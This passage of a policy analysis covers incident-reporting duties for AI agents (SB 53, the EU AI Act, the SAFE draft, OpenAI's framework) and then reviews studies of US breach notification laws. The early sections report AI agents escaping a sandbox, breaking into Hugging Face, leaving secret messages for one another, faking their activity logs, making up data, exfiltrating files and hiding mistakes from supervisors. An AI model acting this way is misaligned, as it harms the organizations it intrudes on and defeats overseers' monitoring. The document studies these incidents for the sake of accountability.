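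Three of the four categories plainly don't apply, because the attack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is deception, and when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena think the exception for evaluations arguably does not apply, since OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to elicit deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* instead reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's wording supports Arnold and Llerena's reading, because it excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

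They consider catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy. A break-in that cost little money is far less serious than one that kills 50 people, and nearly every improvement in a model's abilities could count as raising the risk a little.

The evidence of deception became stronger after the hearing. An independent investigation by METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reports. Faking logs fairly clearly subverts a developer's monitoring. The California official spoke before METR published these findings, so the official's answer might be less certain today. The state could still decide that the incident did not demonstrate enough catastrophic risk.

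This uncertainty is a problem for a reporting rule because a developer may need weeks of investigation to learn whether its model was deceptive, and therefore whether it had to file a report. Arnold and Llerena object that a law should not require a company to have this information before it reports, since reports are supposed to produce it.

In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance. The definitions explain most of the difference. The code of practice makes a serious cybersecurity breach reportable even if nobody is injured, and nobody has to determine whether the model was deceptive. If only the Act's definition of a serious incident applied, lawyers could argue over whether breaking into a server counts as serious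 harm to property. OpenAI's notice doesn't prove that the company had a legal duty to send it, because companies sometimes notify out of caution.

None of these laws required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face. California's reports go to a state office and Europe's to the AI Office. Breach notification law places the duty on the organization whose data leaked, so if the agents had taken personal data, Hugging Face would have had to warn the people concerned. A company that stores data for someone else must warn the owner, but OpenAI was not storing anything for Hugging Face. The rule for publicly traded companies protects investors. A contract or negligence law might require a warning in some cases, though it would probably take a lawsuit to find out.

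Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, but it did not know who the attacker was, so it could not ask what the agents had copied or whether they still held working passwords. The answers could only come from OpenAI's records. The organizations Anthropic reached in July about its test incidents had noticed nothing, so a law that sent the report only to a state office could have left them unaware that anyone had been in their systems.

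### The SAFE draft

The closest proposal to a duty between organizations is an industry draft that Hugging Face helped write. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organizations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a body that would confidentially collect reports of AI incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures, and publish recommendations. No single company or part of the industry would control its findings.

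Members would have to report three kinds of event, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026):

- an AI system accesses or exploits another organization's system without authorization
- an AI system breaches confidential information
- an AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator has begun to suspect that the activity is unauthorized

They would also report certain near misses. The third kind of event is unusual because it depends on what the operator suspects. An operator that notices something odd and lets the agent continue would have to report it even if the agent never gains access. This gives the operator a reason to stop the agent quickly.

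Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A member must report an incident even if the agent's belief that it was in a simulation may explain it. This rule fits Anthropic's test incidents almost exactly. Members also don't have to settle whether the agent was deceptive, the question that makes the California threshold so hard to apply. Engineers can usually establish from logs whether an agent entered a system, but its reasons may stay in dispute for months.

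Members would have to preserve the evidence: the prompts, the agent's traces and tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. An Nvidia executive compared the harness, the software that passes a model's actions to other systems, to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison holds only if the agent cannot alter the recording. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faked some of their logs, so a member would need at least one record that its agents have no permission to edit.

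The draft sets a series of deadlines:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the affected organizations |
| Within 72 hours | Notifies customers of a "credible" exposure of their data |
| Within four business days | Sends a first confidential report to SAFE |
| Within 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where security, law and the investigation allow |
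| Within 90 days | Provides an update on repairs |

Cybersecurity Dive reports the 72-hour limit, and Axios reports the other steps. The order is sensible because the organization that can still limit the damage hears first, while the public report, which needs the most analysis, can wait a month. But the most urgent step is the only one without a specific time limit, and a member's lawyers could interpret "as soon as possible" loosely.

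Some of the 2026 incidents show what the deadlines would require. Anthropic sent its July notices on the next working day after it found the incidents, and published its report well within 30 days. OpenAI waited a month before writing to Australian officials about the Medicare portal, which is not "as soon as possible".

OpenAI and Anthropic do not have to follow the draft. Their agents caused most of the incidents that led to the proposal, but Cybersecurity Dive notes that neither company is a member of the alliance. Members would get no formal safe harbour for disclosing damaging details. An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies want to share. This may be true of security teams, which already exchange information about attackers, but it is less clear that companies will be as open when the attacker is their own agent.

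SAFE remains a proposal. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed it as a request for comments.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

On September 16, 2026, less than two weeks after it confirmed the wiki incident, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment in its own models. The company also released six reports of worrying behavior from the previous six months. Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that agents had made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden mistakes from the people supervising them. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company also introduced an internal process for reporting safety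 issues.

The framework covers behavior that has harmed nobody yet but may indicate how a model will act later, which the state laws mostly leave out. Other developers can use such reports to test their own models for the same fault. OpenAI says its findings on misalignment are for researchers, developers, policymakers and the general public. But an organization harmed by an OpenAI agent needs a direct message that gives the times, the accounts the agent used and a person to call. A public report could reach that organization late or not at all, and it might leave out details the organization's engineers need.

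OpenAI handles its legal duties separately. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own section on reporting critical safety incidents to outside bodies.

### Proposals to widen the duties

GovAI's brief starts from the fact that the public learned about the 2026 incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, government testers and the victims, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It recommends that governments:

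1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions to whoever runs it
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports
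7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry

The second recommendation would close the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed in California. The fourth matters most to a counterparty, because an organization that can't tell whose agent it dealt with, as happened to Wikimedia, doesn't know whom to warn or ask. Independent investigation would be new in Europe too. The EU does not require it, nor does it require developers to routinely share what they learn with one another.

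All seven recommendations are aimed mainly at companies that develop the most advanced models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a summary of their memo to New York State for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that this focus is too narrow. The RAISE Act selects models by the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang would judge risk by how independently an agent acts, where it runs and which tools it can use.

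Matias and Zhang's most striking example is a computer worm that researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated in June 2026. It ran on AI models that anyone can download and changed its strategy as it spread between devices. When people run such a model on their own machines, its developer can't see what it does and has nothing to report. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover model developers, the companies that build tools on the models, and the companies that deploy those tools. They also note that about half of the agents people downloaded by early 2026 were designed to operate in unconstrained environments.

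The soap order supports their case. All three agents could have run on cheap models far below any state's computing threshold, and the companies that knew about the order, the stock and the trucks were all deployers. The amount of computing used to train an agent's model is a poor guide to how many cases the agent can order. But extending duties to deployers would cover thousands of businesses that have no legal department or incident team. Matias and Zhang suggest infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, and common standards for what a report contains. They also warn that developers train some models in ways that reward the models for misleading testers and investigators, and that there is no reliable way yet to prevent this. A deployer that asks its own agent what went wrong should therefore check the answer against other records.

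### The case against early and broad duties

Engineers who spend the first day filling in incident reports have less time to stop the agent. Arnold and Llerena, who support stronger laws, accept that only a small share of incidents need a rapid response from law enforcement and others. They think many events, including the Hugging Face breach, could be reported on a more relaxed schedule. Where a fast report would delay repairs, they suggest that the company send a simple notice that an incident has happened, then a full report once it has dealt with the incident.

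A reporting duty can also discourage the work that uncovers incidents. If a company must report whatever its risk assessments find, but no law says how thorough they must be, the easiest way to comply is to assess less. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for assessments, and let companies combine reports and remove names so that the law doesn't penalize the most thorough companies. Anthropic had no legal obligation to search its old test runs, and a badly drafted rule could have discouraged that search.

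NIST's warning about accidental duties raises a similar difficulty. If telling a customer that an order looks wrong also starts the deadline for reporting to a regulator, the supplier will ask a lawyer before sending the message. The message then reaches the customer hours later, when it is less useful. A drafter can avoid this by stating that a warning to a counterparty is not a report and does not by itself show that the event met any reporting threshold.

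These objections weigh more heavily against reports to authorities than against notices to those affected. Authorities want to know what caused an incident, which takes time to establish. A warehouse manager can hold a shipment after a one-sentence notice, even if it later turns out to be wrong. Arnold and Llerena's relaxed schedule for the Hugging Face breach makes sense for a report to the government, but it would have been too slow for telling Hugging Face which agents had been in its servers.

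### Which duties run between organizations

SB 53, the RAISE Act, Article 73 and the duties for general-purpose models all require companies to report to a government authority. Under the US federal process, companies also report to the government. OpenAI's framework creates no duty to anyone, since the company can change it at will.

The EU AI Act contains one duty between organizations. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If this rule covered purchasing agents, the retailer would have to tell its agent's developer about the mistaken soap order, but not the supplier. The clause in breach law that requires a storage company to warn the data's owner is similarly limited, because it depends on an existing service relationship and on personal data.

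Only SAFE would require a company to warn an organization simply because the company's agent had affected it, even if the two had never done business. SAFE is still a draft, and it would bind only members. Even between members, it would probably not cover the soap order, because the purchasing agent had permission to buy, the sales agent had permission to sell, and no confidential information leaked. Unless the final text treats the order as a near miss, the retailer could discover the mistake on Tuesday and tell no one without breaking a rule in any of these instruments.

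## Whether breach notification laws reduced identity theft

Breach notification laws probably reduced reported identity theft in the United States by a few percent, but the evidence is weaker than the published figures suggest. According to Romanosky and colleagues, identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, rose from about 54 per 100,000 people in 2002 to 87 in 2009, while most states were adopting their laws. Because complaints might have risen even more without the laws, researchers have tried to estimate what would have happened in that case.

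### How a notice could prevent theft

The two main arguments for breach notification laws are that people who receive a notice will protect themselves from identity theft, and that firms will protect their data better to avoid having to send one. Someone who receives a notice can, for example, freeze their credit, which stops a thief from opening an account that requires a credit check.

Breach notices only help people protect themselves if they act on them, and many don't. Romanosky and colleagues cite a survey in which 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach letters. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of 163,000 consumers used the free credit monitoring. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023) puts usual uptake between 9% and 30%.

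Experience of fraud seems to affect whether people protect themselves after a breach. Blascak and Toh (2026), in *Does Experience Matter?*, studied what people did after Equifax, one of the three big US credit agencies, announced a breach in 2017. Past fraud victims were the most likely to freeze their credit files, followed by people who had had a near miss, and then people with no experience of fraud.

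A notice can also help people after a thief has used their identity, because victims who find out sooner tend to lose less money. The main studies don't measure this benefit because they count complaints, and a complaint about a $50 loss counts as much as one about a $5,000 loss.

Counting reported breaches can't show whether notification laws led firms to protect data better, because firms could keep breaches secret before the laws existed. *More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020) examines 8,171 breaches reported from 2005 to 2017. It estimates that reports rose by about 11% after a state adopted a law, with a plausible range from a 1% fall to a 23% rise. Where the state's attorney general also published the notices, known breaches rose by about 28%. Publishing a notice doesn't cause a break-in, so most of this increase must come from breaches that would otherwise have stayed out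 of the databases. A law could therefore prevent many breaches and still increase the number the public hears about.

Comparing breaches with thefts across states doesn't solve the problem either. Bisogni and Asghari found a correlation of 0.77 between the two, but mainly because large states have more of both. It fell to 0.42 when they adjusted thefts for population, and to 0.23 when they also adjusted breaches for the number of firms.

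Identity theft complaints are a better measure because victims could complain to the FTC whether or not their state had a notification law. Complaints have other problems as a measure, but the law did not create those problems.

### Comparing states with and without a law

States adopted breach notification laws at different times, so researchers can use states without one as a comparison. The simplest method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a state that adopted a law with the change in a state that did not. Kesari illustrates it with identity theft reports per 100,000 people in Colorado, which adopted a law in 2006, and New Mexico, which had none at the time.

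| | Colorado | New Mexico | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 92.5 | 83 | 9.5 |
| 2007 | 89 | 87.5 | 1.5 |
| Change | −3.5 | +4.5 | −8 |

Colorado's reports fell by 3.5 per 100,000 people, to 89, while New Mexico's rose by 4.5. If Colorado's would have risen by the same amount without the law, they would have reached 97. The law's estimated effect is therefore eight fewer reports per 100,000 people.

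This calculation assumes parallel trends, which means that without the law, identity theft would have changed by the same amount in both states, even if it started at different levels. Nobody can observe Colorado without its law in 2007, so researchers check whether identity theft changed similarly in the two states in earlier years. Kesari gives Arizona and South Dakota as a pair for which the assumption is less plausible. A comparison of only two states is also vulnerable to chance. If one gang had stolen thousands of identities in New Mexico in 2007, Colorado's law would have looked more effective than it was.

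Synthetic control reduces the dependence on any single comparison state. The researcher builds an artificial Colorado from a weighted average of states without the law, such as 50% New Mexico, 30% Kentucky and 20% Alabama. A computer chooses the weights so that the artificial state matches the real one as closely as possible before the law. In the basic version, no weight can be negative and the weights must add up to one. The estimated effect in each later year is:

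effect = reports in the real state − weighted average of reports in the comparison states

If identity theft rates in a state with a breach notification law and in its comparison group matched closely for many years and separated only after the law, the law is a reasonable explanation for the gap. The gap is weak evidence that the law had an effect if the rates never matched.

Because states adopted laws in different years, Kesari uses staggered synthetic control. The method has to balance matching each adopting state individually with matching all of them well on average. The average match can be good even when individual matches are poor, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

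### The first national estimate

Romanosky and colleagues used a form of difference-in-differences that covers every state at once. They obtained monthly complaint figures from the FTC and grouped them into half-years. With 50 states and 16 half-years from 2002 to 2009, they had 800 observations. In simplified form, their main model is:

log(complaints) = β × law + controls + state effect + period effect + error

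The law variable is 1 when a state has a notification law in force and 0 otherwise. The state effect, or state fixed effect, accounts for lasting differences between states, such as Arizona having more identity theft than North Dakota. The period effect, or time fixed effect, accounts for anything that affects every state at once, such as a national news story. The controls include income, unemployment, population, complaints about other kinds of fraud, and laws that give people credit freezes or free credit reports. After these adjustments, β is approximately the percentage change in complaints associated with the law.

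The working version of the paper estimates that the laws reduced complaints by 5.7% (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 9.8%), and the version published in 2011 gives 6.1%. The result depends somewhat on the choice of model. With complaints per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm, the reduction was about 4.1% and only marginally significant. Nearly all of the effect appeared in the more urban states.

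The effect may also have been temporary. In a separate test of timing, complaints were about 3% lower a year after adoption, but the effect was not significant at six or 18 months. The paper suggests that people may have taken more care at first, then stopped paying attention as the letters kept coming.

Legislators may have acted because identity theft was already unusually high in their state, in which case complaints might have fallen back anyway. The study found no sign that states with more theft passed laws earlier or faster. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced California's bill, partly credited its passage to "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures". If chance played a similar part elsewhere, the timing of the laws is more useful for comparing states than if every state had acted in a crisis.

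The size of the effect is harder to explain. The paper's abstract describes the 5.7% as a reduction in identity theft caused by breaches, but the regression counts all identity theft complaints, including those that began with a stolen wallet. In one study of Secret Service cases cited in the paper, about a quarter of the thefts with a known source began at firms. If that share is typical and the laws affected only thefts that began at firms, they would have had to prevent more than a fifth of those thefts to reduce the total by 5.7%. A survey attributed only 12% of thefts to dealings with firms, although 56% of its victims didn't know the cause. At 12%, the laws would have had to prevent almost half. Letters that many people ignored seem unlikely to have done that alone, so either firms improved their security considerably or some of the reduction had another cause.

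### Which parts of the laws mattered

Kesari examined each provision of the laws separately, using annual FTC reports from 2000 to 2020. The table shows the estimated change after states adopted each provision. The last two columns show how far the synthetic states were from the real ones before adoption, so lower numbers mean a better match.

| Provision | Change in reports per 100,000 people | Percentage change | Mismatch of the average | Mismatch of individual states |
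|---|---|---|---|---|
| First notification law | −4.50 | −5.55% | 0.113 | 0.337 |
| Notice to a state regulator | −10.67 | −9.58% | 0.073 | 0.420 |
| Notice to credit agencies | −10.43 | −7.71% | 0.021 | 0.562 |
| Fixed time limit | −7.88 | −9.32% | 0.459 | 0.448 |
| Private right to sue | −3.66 | −3.40% | 0.026 | 0.250 |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +5.15 | +4.91% | 0.011 | 0.060 |
| Coverage of encrypted data taken with its key | −15.65 | −11.46% | 0.030 | 0.247 |

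Kesari estimates that a state's first notification law reduced identity theft reports by 5.55%, which is close to the estimate of Romanosky and colleagues. This is hard to reconcile with Kesari's statement in the policy discussion that there is little evidence that the basic requirement affected reports. The larger reductions came from provisions that some states added to the basic requirement.

A state attorney general can investigate a breached company, sue it or warn the public. A credit agency can offer freezes and watch for suspicious applications. Kesari concludes that it makes a difference to notify bodies that have more expertise and resources than the average consumer, but the data can't show how. A firm might improve its security because it fears an investigation, or the regulator might be better at reaching the people affected.

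The regulator estimate depends heavily on a few states. Arizona's estimated fall was more than 100 reports per 100,000 people, compared with about 11 for the average state. Kesari reports excluding states that adopted the rule after 2017, but lists August 2018 as the date of Arizona's rule. When Kesari removed states with a poor match, the estimated reduction dropped from 10.1% (the appendix's figure for the full sample) to 5.97%. Removing only the extreme estimates gave 8.42%. The credit agency estimate changed less in the same test, from 7.61% to 7.02%, although it has the worst match for individual states.

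**Time limits.** The 9.32% reduction has by far the worst average match in the table. On Kesari's list, only Ohio, Wisconsin, Vermont and Florida had a fixed limit before 2016. The study also treats all limits alike, and most were 45, 60 or 90 days, so it can't show whether 45 days works better than 90, let alone whether 24 hours works better than 72.

Letting consumers sue had a small effect on identity theft, and reports of it rose in Maryland, Louisiana and South Carolina. Courts often dismiss these lawsuits when the victim can't put a dollar value on the harm, such as worry about what a thief might do later.

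Most states exempt encrypted data from breach notification, but many of the exemptions did not address cases where the thief also takes the key. Identity theft reports fell by 11.46% in states that closed this loophole, the largest reduction in the study. According to Kesari, California's legislators expected the change to work mainly by making firms adopt encryption, rather than by producing more letters to consumers.

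Overall, Kesari attributes the laws' effects mostly to people protecting themselves and little to the threat of a damaged reputation. The encryption result fits this only partly, since it seems to come from better security. The encryption rule may have worked because it specified exactly what firms had to do, whereas the prospect of bad publicity gives them only a general reason to be careful.

Some states require a notice even if the firm concludes that the breach is unlikely to harm anyone, and reports of identity theft in those states rose by 4.91%. Kesari doubts that the requirement increased theft directly. One possible explanation is that firms in other states must investigate a breach before they can skip the notice, and being able to investigate improves their security. People who receive more letters may also check their accounts and report more of the theft they find, though Kesari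 sees little evidence for this. The figure is poor evidence that notices about minor breaches do harm, because it comes from only about six states, including Texas, New York and Georgia, and most of them adopted the requirement together with their first notification law.

States often adopted several provisions on the same day, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Florida introduced notice to regulators, notice to credit agencies and a time limit in July 2014, so any later fall in Florida's reports counts toward all three estimates. New York introduced notice to regulators, notice to credit agencies and the duty to notify about low-risk breaches on the same day in 2005, so the same change in its reports counts toward two negative estimates and one positive one. The controls cover age, race, education, internet access and credit card use, but not the other provisions of the law.

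Because the method doesn't produce ordinary confidence intervals, Kesari ran 500 simulations that assigned a provision to random states at random times. The real estimate was near the edge of the simulated results, which suggests that it was not just noise. However, the simulations don't show which of several provisions adopted together was responsible.

Kesari also converts the estimates into money, at $6,900 for each reported theft. This combines an average loss of $1,300 with 200 hours of the victim's time at $28 an hour. Nationwide, notice to regulators would save about $243 million. The study's table gives a cost of $345 million for the low-risk provision, but this seems to be an arithmetic error, because 5.15 extra reports per 100,000 people would cost about $117 million.

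### A test of clearer notices

In 2016 California began requiring breach notices to follow a set format, with plain headings such as "What Happened" and "What You Can Do". Companies there already had to notify people, so the change lets researchers test whether clearer notices work better. Kesari tested this in a 2022 article on medical identity theft, which is the use of another person's details to get treatment or make false insurance claims.

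Studying medical identity theft addresses a weakness of most state comparisons. A national retailer may send the same breach letter to customers everywhere, so a California law can also change what people in the comparison states receive. Hospitals and health insurers more often operate or keep their records within one state.

The study used complaints to another federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and compared California with a synthetic version of the state. An early version of the study found between 0.01 and 0.07 fewer complaints a month per 100,000 people, depending on the model. The gap grew over time, but in the first months it was too small to distinguish from no effect. People nationwide filed only about 12,000 complaints over roughly seven years, so a few dozen more or fewer could change the result. The study is therefore weak evidence that clearer notices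 help, though they may well do so.

### Why the studies disagree

Sullivan and Maniff (2016) also looked at individual provisions, using a regression on data up to 2015. Kesari reports that they too found less identity theft where laws required notice to regulators and credit agencies or let consumers sue. But they found more theft where laws had encryption rules, time limits or an exemption for low-risk breaches, while Kesari found less for all three.

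Romanosky and colleagues found no difference between strict laws and weaker ones. They counted a law as strict if it required notice whenever someone had acquired the data, covered all types of organization and let consumers sue. In Kesari's estimates, requiring notice whenever data is acquired is associated with more reports, and letting consumers sue is associated with fewer. If both estimates are right, the two would largely cancel out, and strict laws would look no better than others.

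Bisogni and Asghari conclude that adopting a breach notification law "slightly reduces" identity theft. They used a Bayesian multilevel model, which gives each state its own baseline but keeps the baselines close together unless the data clearly separate them. They rejected difference-in-differences because the states' trends were not parallel. When they tried that method on reported breaches, the result was compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a half. Greenwood and Vaaler found no effect on identity theft reports.

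Some of the disagreement comes from how regressions handle states that adopted laws at different times. A regression with state and time effects can use early adopters as a comparison for later ones. Suppose one state adopts a law in 2005 and its reports are still falling in 2007, when a second state adopts the same law. Even if the law works equally well in both, using the first state as the comparison will understate its effect in the second. This can make a helpful law look harmful. Staggered synthetic control avoids the problem by comparing adopters with states that don't yet have the law, but those states run out as more adopt it.

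The period studied also matters. Romanosky and colleagues' data end in 2009, while Kesari's run to 2020, by which time every state had a law. If national companies had already changed their practices to comply with California's law, laws passed years later in other states would have changed less. Such spillovers make the laws look less effective than they are, because states without a law benefit too.

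The complaint data are a problem for nearly all of the studies. Many victims never report the theft, and some discover it only months or years later, when a bank contacts them or someone applies for government benefits in their name. The FTC also receives reports from other agencies, including about half of the state attorneys general, so those states probably appear to have more theft. State effects can account for a constant difference in reporting, but not for a change that happens around the time a state adopts a law.

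Notices may themselves lead to more complaints. Someone who gets a letter may check a credit report, find a false account and tell the FTC. Reported theft would then rise even if actual theft stayed the same or fell, and the studies would underestimate the benefit of the laws. Romanosky and colleagues tried to control for this by counting how often two newspapers in each state mentioned "identity theft", and their result held. But newspaper coverage measures how much the public hears about identity theft, and a letter about your own Social Security number is more likely than a news story to make you check your accounts.

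A small reduction still seems more likely than none, since several methods suggest one. However, Romanosky and colleagues, Bisogni and Asghari, and Kesari all used the same FTC complaints, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Among individual provisions, notice to regulators and notice to credit agencies have the best support, because Kesari agrees with Sullivan and Maniff on both. The evidence on time limits is much weaker, as the same two studies disagree about whether such limits help.

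### What carries over to AI agents

The results for regulators and credit agencies suggest that a notice works better when it goes to someone who can act on it. This is probably true for agents too. In the soap order, the supplier is more like a credit agency than like a consumer who gets a letter. A marketplace operator could do even more, since it could warn every company whose agents trade there, much as a credit agency can protect many people at once.

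The regulator result is harder to apply to agents. If firms improved their security because they feared an investigation, a similar rule for agents would need an authority that can investigate and impose penalties, and an exchange that only collects reports might not have the same effect. If regulators helped mainly by getting warnings to more people, an exchange without legal powers could provide some of the same benefit.

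The size of these effects does not carry over to losses between businesses, because the studies measured crimes against consumers. A supplier can often cancel a mistaken order completely, so an early notice could prevent far more than 6% or 10% of the loss, while a late notice could prevent almost none of it.

Nobody has a comparable set of complaints about failures between agents. Anyone who wants to test a notification rule for agents will need to record losses, such as canceled orders and wasted deliveries, before the rule takes effect. It would also help if some marketplaces adopted the rule earlier than others, so that researchers could compare them. Counting notices would have the same problem as counting breaches, because the number would rise as soon as companies had to send them.

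## How firms responded to the laws

Legislators expected breach notification laws to make firms protect personal data better, but researchers disagree about whether that happened. There is less doubt that many breaches never become public, even where the law requires notice. This makes the disagreement hard to settle, because studies of firms' security mostly count only disclosed breaches.

### Whether firms had fewer breaches

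*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states adopted the laws. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (Kim, Wang and Wu, 2024) found that firms had significantly fewer breaches. Both studies use difference-in-differences, the method used to compare Colorado and New Mexico, but on different data.

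| | Vaaler and Greenwood | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they compare | 50 states and the District of Columbia, each year from 2005 to 2019 | Individual firms |
| Compared with | Other states, including many that already had a law | Firms not subject to a law |
| Outcomes | Known breaches and exposed records | Breaches, appointments of IT executives, repairs to IT controls |
| Result | No clear change | Fewer breaches, more appointments, more repairs |

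The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Vaaler and Greenwood's estimates are consistent with a moderate improvement in security. With controls for state and year effects, their best estimate is a 4% fall in the number of breaches, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 24% to a rise of about 21%. For the number of exposed records, the interval runs from a 71% fall to more than a quadrupling.

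Vaaler and Greenwood call their results "precisely estimated nulls", meaning that the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. Their test for this is too easy to pass. It counts an effect on exposed records as meaningful only if a law cuts their number by more than 80%. For the number of breaches, they compare a coefficient for proportional change with a benchmark measured in breaches per year, so the test can't show that the effect is small.

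Vaaler and Greenwood's method also relies heavily on comparing new adopters with states that already had a law, which can hide a law's effect. Only about 15% of the weight in their estimate for exposed records comes from comparisons with states that had no law yet. Those comparisons show a fall of almost 80%, though that figure is probably very imprecise. They also tried a newer method that avoids the problem and still found no clear fall in exposed records, but that method had no version for the number of breaches.

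Differences between the samples could explain some of the remaining conflict. Kim and colleagues found the largest effect among firms that relied on sensitive customer data, held many digital assets or operated under stricter privacy rules. Their sample probably consists mostly of listed companies, which must disclose weaknesses in their internal controls. A state's total also includes small businesses and government agencies, which may have responded less. Vaaler and Greenwood found no fall when they left out the 500 largest listed companies, but they did not test those companies separately.

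The spillovers that complicate the identity theft studies affect this one too, because national firms may have improved their security as soon as California's law took effect. Vaaler and Greenwood's data begin in 2005, too late to measure any such change. Breach databases also often assign a breach to the state where the firm has its headquarters, even when most of the customers live in other states.

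The most serious problem is that the laws also make breaches more visible, which affects any count of reported breaches. Suppose firms in a state have 100 breaches a year and 50 become public. After a law passes, they have 80 breaches and 50 become public. The public count stays the same even though breaches have fallen by a fifth. Vaaler and Greenwood consider it highly unlikely that two such changes would cancel out. They repeated the analysis without the breach data from state attorneys general and again found no fall. This removes one source of extra visibility, but a customer who gets a notification letter can still take it to a newspaper.

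The fall that Kim and colleagues found is more persuasive because the laws bring more breaches to light. Firms could have produced the same fall by looking for breaches less carefully or hiding more of them. But firms subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint executives who specialized in IT and to repair weaknesses in their IT controls, and neither depends on whether a firm discloses its breaches. Hiring an executive shows effort but doesn't prove that fewer intruders got in. Still, the laws probably led some firms with a lot of customer data to improve their security, even if state totals barely changed.

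### Whether customers leave after a breach

The idea that public disclosure pushes firms to improve their security depends partly on firms' fear of losing customers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, looked for such losses after the 2014 breach at Home Depot, the largest US home improvement retailer. Criminals had stolen 56 million card numbers over several months.

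The breach affected the whole chain, so there were no unaffected Home Depot stores to use as a comparison. Hydari and colleagues instead compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the main competitor, with 114 stores that were farther away. If angry customers switched to Lowe's, the stores near one should have lost more sales. The data covered 20 weeks of debit card payments that one large bank processed for these stores.

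The study found no sign of lost business. The estimated effect on sales was zero, but the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 16% to a rise of about 19%. The estimate for store visits is more precise, ranging from a 5% fall to a 7% rise. Even a 3% loss of business would matter to a company with $83 billion in annual revenue, and the study could easily miss a loss of that size. It would also miss customers who put off buying a new kitchen, since they would reduce sales at both groups of stores.

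Hydari and colleagues suggest that the laws may therefore be ineffective. Their evidence does not fully support this, because firms may also fear lawsuits, investigations and the cost of sending notices. Home Depot warned investors about liabilities, litigation and repairs, but did not mention lost customers. The Home Depot breach is also an awkward test of a disclosure law, because the journalist Brian Krebs revealed it before the company did.

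Other research finds modest losses. Hydari and colleagues cite work by Janakiraman and others on a retailer that had a breach in one of its sales channels. Customers spent less in that channel and moved to an unaffected one, but the effect faded over time. *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017) cites two studies of how investors react. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang found that share prices fell by 0.6% on the day a firm disclosed a privacy breach, and Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan found a loss of 2.1% within two days of a security breach becoming public. These figures cover only breaches that the public heard about, so they don't measure the losses that firms avoided by staying silent.

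### Estimating how many breaches stay hidden

Researchers can't count unreported breaches directly, but they can compare places where the rules make disclosure more or less likely. Bisogni and colleagues describe known breaches as the tip of an iceberg. Some breaches drop out at each step before becoming public, since the firm has to detect the breach and notify someone, and the news then has to reach the press or a public database.

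In 2014, the attorneys general of four states published the breach notices they received. Those states had only about 14% of US firms, but the published notices accounted for about 40% of all known breaches. The total also varies by database. For the same year, the database that Vaaler and Greenwood later used listed 330 breaches, while the one that Bisogni and colleagues chose listed 783.

Bisogni and colleagues analyzed 1,502 breaches from 2014 and 2015. They assumed that organizations in the same sector are equally likely to have a breach in every state. Any remaining difference between states in the number of public breaches should then come from the states' laws or from other factors the researchers could control for, such as crime rates and household income.

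| Provision | Change in public breaches | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general publishes the notices | +43% | +7% to +93% |
| Firms must notify credit agencies | +34% | +11% to +61% |
| Firms may skip notice if they judge harm unlikely | −21% | −35% to −3% |

Limits on fines and a private right to sue made no clear difference. Bisogni and colleagues estimate that 1,264 breaches would have become public in 2015, instead of 781, if every state had required notice to credit agencies, published the notices and removed the exemption for low-risk breaches. This estimate excludes breaches that firms failed to detect or illegally hid.

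The result for the exemption is fragile. Financial firms and other businesses often operate in many states, so the law of their headquarters state may not be the one that matters. When Bisogni and colleagues left out both sectors, the 21% reduction disappeared, and the effect of notifying credit agencies shrank to about 24% but remained significant.

Breaches that become public are also not typical. In states where customers were the main people who could alert the press, the median public breach involved thousands of records. Public breaches were smallest in states where the attorney general published the notices. Small breaches elsewhere probably did not become public because few people knew about them.

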